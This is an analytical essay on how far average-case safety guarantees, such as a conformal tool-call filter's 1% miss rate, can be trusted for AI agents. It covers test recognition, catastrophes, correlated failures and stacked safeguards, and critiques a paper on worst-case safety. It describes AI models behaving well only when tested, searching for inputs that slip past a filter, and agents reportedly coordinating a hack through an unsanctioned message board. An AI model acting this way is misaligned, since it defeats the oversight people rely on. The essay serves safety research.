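Partial recognition distorts test results without making them useless. Suppose that a model classifies 90% of tests as tests but also mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. It does harm in 0.1% of the tasks that it classifies as tests and in 1% of the others. Evaluators would then see harm in 0.19% of tests, while users would see it in about 0.96% of real tasks, five times as often. Evaluators who ran 3,000 tests would still see harm in about six. If they know that the model mistakes 10% of their tests for real tasks, they can also calculate that the rate of harm in deployment is at most 0.19% divided by 10%, or 1.9%, provided that the model's behavior depends only on how it classifies the task. The situation in Srivastava's example arises only when recognition is almost perfect, with the model mistaking about one test in a million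 for a real task.

A difference in behavior is still weak evidence of intent. Safety training often uses short, artificial scenarios, and a model may have learned to be careful in scenarios like these. A model that behaves well in tests in order to get deployed could produce the same figures. Evaluators may learn more by changing only what is at stake in a scenario. If the model is more careful when good behavior would lead to deployment than when it would not, that supports a strategic explanation. A single result could still come from another feature of the wording, so the pattern would have to hold across many scenarios.

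A sceptic can argue that most failures of current models need no strategic explanation. The sequence model that broke the rules in over 80% of its attempts was far too small to plan. The models in Hu and Su's experiment changed their answers because of a few invented remarks, which looks more like suggestibility than a hidden aim. To fail strategically, a model would have to pursue a consistent goal across situations, recognize when somebody is checking, and behave differently then. Selection and unfamiliar inputs are simpler explanations, so it is reasonable to try them first.

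This is a good argument about how to interpret a single failure, but it is less reassuring about the future. Selection can favor models that misbehave only outside tests, even if none of them has a goal. Imagine 1,000 versions of a model, of which 900 misbehave in tests, 90 never misbehave, and 10 misbehave only in real use. A developer who discards every version that fails a test is left with 100, and the share with a hidden fault has risen from 1% to 10%. A version chosen at random from those 100 is still much safer than one chosen from the original 1,000, but further testing of the same kind can't reduce the 10%.

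If the calibration calls come from tests and the agent acts differently in use, exchangeability fails and the coverage guarantee no longer applies, whether the cause is snow, training habits or strategy. But the cause does affect what the operator should do next. More realistic tests should help against a learned habit, while a strategic model would respond to any signs of testing that remained.

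The operator can avoid the question by drawing the calibration calls from real use. If reviewers pick past calls at random, nothing at the time of a call shows whether it will be reviewed. In Srivastava's example, where a tenth of deployment inputs are triggers and each one causes harm, reviewing 29 randomly chosen deployment inputs gives a 95% chance of finding the fault, while testing takes three million inputs. Real harmful calls are usually much rarer. If they make up one call in 10,000, reviewers have to read about 30,000 calls for the same chance. Reviewers also find harm only after it has happened, and by then other copies of the same agent may have done the same thing.

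## Weighing an average-case guarantee against catastrophes

Finding a missed call afterwards is useful mainly when somebody can still repair the damage, which is unlikely if the call erased the only copy of a hospital's records. A *catastrophe* is a failure whose harm nobody can undo or make up for with good performance elsewhere. The filter's 1% bound is an *average-case guarantee*, which limits how often failures occur over a distribution of inputs. A *worst-case guarantee* rules out failure on any input in a stated set. An operator who fears a catastrophe would prefer a worst-case guarantee, but usually has only an average-case one and must decide how much weight to give it.

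### Low stakes and high stakes

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed dividing the safety problem by how much is at stake. Stakes are low when no small group of decisions matters much. People can then notice errors and retrain the system before the harm adds up, so they only need to care about its average behavior over long periods. The system may perform badly for a while after its inputs change, but this does little harm.

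Christiano also gave a formal version. Suppose a system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost if the system behaves well ever after, and let k be the number of decisions it makes before it can learn from the current one. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρk√T.

This total grows more slowly than T, so the allowed loss per decision shrinks. If the constant is 1 and k is 100, the limit after a million decisions is 100,000ρ, or 0.1ρ per decision. After 100 million decisions it is 0.01ρ per decision. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the value of everything, and a system can cause that loss while staying within the limit. The usual proof that training achieves such a limit also requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, which neural networks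 don't have. Christiano expected a similar limit to hold for them in practice.

The stakes depend on an AI system's surroundings as well as on the system itself. They are high if the system can seize resources or tamper with its own training faster than people can retrain it. Christiano argued in 2018 that such cases need worst-case guarantees, because a powerful system could quickly do irreversible damage. In his view, it must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability.

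He asked for this protection only against some failures. He called a failure *benign* if a system performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle a situation, and *malign* if it stays competent but works towards an unintended goal. He thought excluding all benign failures was neither necessary nor possible, but he hoped to exclude malign ones by searching for them, using formal verification and inspecting the system's internal workings. A search can miss many failures. In one of his examples, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so a year of searching finds only eight more failures than a day does.

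This approach still uses probabilities. In a 2016 model of catastrophes, Christiano judged a learning algorithm by its probability of catastrophic failure and by how well it performs otherwise. The disagreement with average-case methods is mostly about what kind of evidence can justify a low estimate of that probability.

### Harms that take many failures

Some serious harms require many separate failures. Copying a large database out of a company might take 1,000 transfers, each of them a harmful call. If the operator shuts the agent down at the first blocked call, the agent has practically no chance of finishing when misses are independent and a 1% chance when they always coincide, as with the 20 harmful calls in one task. If a blocked call has no consequences, the agent can keep trying, and 100,000 attempts produce 1,000 independent misses on average.

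The stakes also depend on how quickly reviewers find the harmful calls that the filter misses. Suppose the filter receives 100 harmful calls a day and reviewers find the missed ones within a week. In an ordinary week, seven harmful calls run. If a new kind of call always gets past the filter, 700 run. A harm that takes 1,000 misses is low-stakes in either case, but one that takes 500 is low-stakes only while the filter keeps working. Christiano's formula uses the more cautious count, because it multiplies ρ by all k decisions made during the delay, not just the share that normally go wrong.

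Someone has to understand the calls as well as notice them. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps, and things could still go badly wrong if people couldn't tell what the steps were leading to. The operator has the same problem when each call looks harmless on its own.

### What a very large loss does to the average

Conformal risk control seems suited to catastrophes because it can count some failures as worse than others. Its condition for choosing a setting, in the form given by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, includes the term B/(n+1), where B is the worst possible loss. Even if none of the n calibration cases causes any loss, this term alone must not exceed α. The procedure therefore needs

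n ≥ B/α − 1.

The table gives this number for α = 0.01, where a loss of 1 is the damage from an ordinary missed call.

| Worst loss (B) | Harmful calls needed | Time to collect them at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 99,999 | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 99,999,999 | about 2,700 years |
| Unlimited | No number is enough | – |

With fewer calls, the procedure falls back on its strictest setting and the filter blocks everything.

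An operator could get around the requirement by tolerating a higher expected loss. With B at a million and α raised to 10,000, 99 calls are enough again. But this limit allows a 1% chance of the worst loss on every harmful call. If the expected loss is kept at 0.01, the worst loss can have a probability of at most one in 100 million, and showing this without further assumptions takes about 100 million cases.

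The calibration calls will probably contain no catastrophe, so the procedure accounts for catastrophes almost entirely through B, which somebody has to choose. If the true worst loss is ten times the chosen B, the limit on the expected loss becomes 10α. A small misjudgment loosens the limit only modestly, but for harms such as a war or a pandemic, nobody knows the worst loss to within a factor of ten.

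*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to *conditional value at risk*, which is the average loss over the worst cases, for instance the worst 1%. This is closer to what the operator fears, but it is still an average. If fewer than 1% of calls cause any loss, the average over the worst 1% is 100 times the average over all calls, so limiting it to some value is the same as limiting the overall average to a hundredth of that value. The extended guarantee still requires losses that are exchangeable and never rise as strictness increases.

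### Copies that fail together

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is one per day, whether the copies fail independently or all at once. But if they fail all at once, the risk is quite different, because most days have no failures and about one day in 1,000 has 1,000 failures.

| Event on a given day | Copies fail independently | Copies fail only together |
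|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| At least ten failures | about 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| All 1,000 fail | practically impossible | 0.1% |

Independent failures are much worse than joint failures if a single failure is a catastrophe, but joint failures are worse by a factor of nearly 10,000 if a catastrophe requires ten failures on the same day. A limit on the average failure rate allows either pattern, so the operator has to find out separately how the failures are related.

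There are good reasons to expect joint failures. Copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others, and a single web page with planted instructions can reach all of them. Agents can also coordinate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to organize a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

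### When the assumptions may be false

A vendor's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The vendor's figure is only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the assumptions hold. Suppose that figure is one in a million over the life of the filter, there is a 1% chance that the assumptions are false, and a catastrophe is 10% likely if they are false. The total probability is then about 0.1%, a thousand times the stated figure. A better calculation that lowers the stated figure to one in a billion would still leave the total at about 0.1%.

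A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

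They also separate three parts of an argument that can fail: the general theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. For the filter, the theory is the coverage theorem, which has a short and well-checked proof. The model is the claim that the calls are exchangeable and the labels correct. The calculation is the code that sets the threshold. If the theory has a 99.99% chance of being right, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%, the whole argument has a 98.9% chance of being sound, and most of the doubt comes from the model. Checking where the calibration calls came from would therefore help much more than checking the proof again.

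Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, uncertainty could just as well make the true probability lower, but they point out that it can't be much lower than a stated one in a million. The correction matters much less for moderate probabilities. With the same 1% chance of a false assumption and 10% chance of failure if it is false, a stated 1% becomes 1.09%. An operator can therefore rely on the filter's 1% without being very sure of its assumptions, but would need to be almost certain of the assumptions behind a claim of one in a million.

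A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed with probability 0.01%, and the total in the vendor's case falls from about 1,000 in a million to about 11. Two tests that use the same reviewers' labels are not independent. Outside checks seem to be rare in alignment research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attack test of its main claim, though the sample is small and only one person coded it.

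Navaie uses aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours as an analogy, not as a target for AI. AI systems lack the failure records, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that would give such a number a clear meaning. Navaie asks for stronger evidence where a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough.

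### Where a low average still counts

A coverage guarantee can reduce the risk of catastrophes caused by accidents. Suppose the operator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 3% from accidents, 1% from attackers and 1% from the agent's own optimization. A filter that stops 99% of the accidental ones lowers the total from about 5% to about 2%. If accidents contribute only 0.1%, the same filter lowers the total only from 2.1% to about 2%. Judging the guarantee's value therefore requires an estimate of how much of the risk comes from accidents, which the guarantee doesn't provide.

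The 99% must also hold for catastrophic calls specifically, since a filter can meet it on average over all harmful calls and still miss every call in some group. The operator can calibrate on catastrophic calls alone, but will probably have to stage them in a copy of the system, and real ones may differ from the staged ones.

If the filter does stop 99% of catastrophic calls, it can help a lot when such calls are rare. Suppose the agent accidentally makes one a year. Without the filter, a catastrophe happens in the first year. With it, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 10%. If the agent makes 100 such calls a year, the chance is 63% in the first year, and the filter only delays the harm.

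A low average miss rate can also stay low when the inputs change somewhat. By the Mα inequality, a miss rate of 0.001% can rise to at most 0.1% if the density ratio M is at most 100. Quantilizers and conformal policy control limit M by design. No such limit applies to an attacker who sends only calls that the filter misses.

Average-case tests can also reject bad systems with little effort. A system that often fails on ordinary inputs has already failed any worst-case standard that includes those inputs, so testers don't need to spend weeks attacking it. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) gives two examples from spaceflight. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, so one realistic test would have revealed it. The first software delivered for the Space Shuttle had a more than 1% chance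 of failing to synchronize at start-up, and about 300 realistic start-ups would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem. Both systems had been built to very high standards, so such tests are worth running even when a developer seems unlikely to need them.

### Whether stacked safeguards multiply

Operators rarely rely on a single filter. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance of harm is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

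Reality probably lies between these extremes, and even a small chance of shared failure removes most of the benefit. The middle column below assumes a 1% chance of a condition that defeats every safeguard, such as an agent disguising its purpose well. When that condition is absent, the safeguards fail independently, at a rate that keeps each one's overall failure rate at 10%.

| Number of safeguards | All independent | 1% chance of a shared failure | Always fail together |
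|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 10% |

After the third safeguard, adding more of the same kind provides almost no extra protection. It would be better to add one that works under the condition that makes the others fail together, even if it is less reliable overall. Suppose an existing filter misses 10% of harmful calls. Adding a second filter that misses 5%, all of them among the calls the first one misses, leaves a combined miss rate of 5%. Adding a cruder filter that misses 20%, independently of the first, leaves a combined miss rate of 2%.

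Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven methods for making AI systems safe. They asked which of seven conditions could make each method fail, such as sudden jumps in capability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behavior. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels all fit easily into current practice, but the same five conditions could make all three fail. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model generalizes from its safety training in a dangerous way.

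Dung and Mai call this assessment exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than measured failure rates. Some entries are doubtful. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as having no problems with deception or collusion, although they write that it may be prone to both. Methods that share a failure condition each have some chance of failing under it, but they won't necessarily fail together. Even so, anyone who multiplies the methods' failure rates would need to explain why the shared conditions don't matter.

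One of the most useful additions to the tool-call filter may be a safeguard that makes harm reversible. If backups reduce the worst loss from a million to 1,000, conformal risk control needs a calibration set of 100,000 calls instead of 100 million. Backups turn part of a high-stakes problem into a low-stakes one, but only if the agent can't delete them. Otherwise, a single misunderstanding could destroy both the data and the backups.

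### Confidence that a flaw is absent

Engineers of critical software have an alternative to proving that failures are rare, which is to argue that the flaw doesn't exist. Bertolino and Strigini compare the two approaches. Let p be the probability that a program is free of dangerous flaws, and θ its failure rate per use if it is not. The chance that it gets through T independent uses without failing is

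p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)^T.

The chance of survival never falls below p, however large T becomes. If the evidence concerns only the failure rate, p counts as zero and the chance shrinks towards zero as T grows. The table gives that chance for three of Bertolino and Strigini's examples and for the tool-call filter, where each use is one harmful call.

| System | Uses over its life | Failure rate 10⁻⁹ | Failure rate 10⁻⁷ | 90% confidence in no flaw |
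|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear shutdown system | 60 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | at least 90% |
| Tool-call filter, ten years | 365,000 | 99.96% | 96.4% | at least 90% |
| Flight-critical system, whole fleet | 3.6 million | 99.6% | 70% | at least 90% |
| Critical system in a car, a million sold | 3 billion | 5% | practically zero | at least 90% |

A low failure rate is the better evidence for the nuclear system, but 90% confidence that the car has no flaw is far more reassuring than a failure rate of one in a billion. Butler and Finelli explained why nobody could demonstrate that rate by testing.

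Such confidence is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini think it is plausible for very simple programs that people have checked thoroughly, and for specific kinds of failure that a formal proof excludes. Even a proof is about an abstract description of the program, which may not match the computer that runs it or what its users need.

The tool-call filter doesn't qualify, because it misses nine of its own calibration calls, but parts of the system around it might. A rule that denies the agent's account permission to delete backups can be short enough to check completely. It also covers every way of writing the deletion command, which the filter isn't guaranteed to do. The operator still has to consider whether the agent could obtain another account's credentials, which involves a larger system with more room for flaws.

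The probability p needs evidence, and a natural source is the record of similar programs. The formula that gave a developer with ten successes an 11/12 chance of an eleventh requires 98 earlier programs without a flaw for 99% confidence. Bertolino and Strigini note that hardly anybody collects such records and that few programs are similar enough to count.

Ordinary tests still help, because p doesn't indicate how often a flawed program would fail. Suppose the operator is 90% confident that a rule has no flaw, and that a flawed version would fail on 1% of harmful calls. After 299 tests without a failure, the operator can be 99.5% confident. If a flawed version would fail on only one call in a million, the same tests barely change the operator's confidence. Average-case testing can therefore make flaws that cause frequent failures unlikely, but ruling out flaws that rarely cause failures requires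 other kinds of argument.

### Whether only the worst case counts for capable systems

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that average-case analysis means little for highly capable AI. Such a system is a powerful optimizer, so if its goals are wrong, it will search for the rare cases in which safeguards fail. It may also behave well only during tests, and one failure may be irreversible. Yao supports this view with mathematical results that, according to the paper, show it is impossible to guarantee that a capable system is safe.

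Those results can't show that averages don't matter, because Yao's paper assumes this from the start. It defines a system as safe only if somebody has proved that it causes no catastrophic harm on any possible input. Under this definition, a system with a failure rate of one in a trillion is as unsafe as one with a failure rate of one in ten.

Yao's central result is that checking a system is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The proof applies to systems with m-bit inputs and error limits below 2^(−m). There are only 2^m such inputs, so if all are equally likely, an error rate below 2^(−m) means no errors. The theorem therefore covers only checking that a system makes no errors, although the paper presents it as covering small error rates too.

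Yao's theorem applies to a practical requirement such as 10⁻⁹ only when the input has 29 bits or fewer, and a computer can then simply try all of the 537 million or fewer inputs. With 30 bits or more, 2^(−m) is smaller than 10⁻⁹, so the theorem doesn't apply. This contradicts Yao's claim that such a requirement falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. For larger systems, by the rule of three, checking the requirement takes three billion trials without a failure, however long the input is. The difficulty is running that many trials and making them represent real use, not computational complexity.

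According to another theorem, safe systems make up a vanishing share of all possible ones. But in an experiment on 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, Yao found that 0.372%, or about one in 270, had a probability of harm below 1%. Those policies were simpler than the networks in the theorem, but the theorem's proof also has a gap. According to the proof, an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe, including one that exceeds the required safety margin. But if the margin varies continuously, as it does in the proof, a small enough change leaves such a network safe.

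The paper's best argument for strict standards is that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with one catastrophic error per billion decisions, would cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. This is a good reason to demand more than a low error rate when a system makes so many decisions. But the calculation is itself average-case, so Yao's argument depends on averages being relevant.

Yao's point about optimization is more persuasive, because a system that searches without limit for calls that get past a filter will find them however rare they are. But capable systems differ in how much they search and in what they search for. If a filter misses 0.001% of an agent's harmful drafts, it misses at most 0.01% when the agent submits the best of ten drafts and at most 1% when it submits the best of 1,000. The low average therefore guarantees strong protection with ten drafts, weaker protection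 with 1,000, and none with 100,000 or more.
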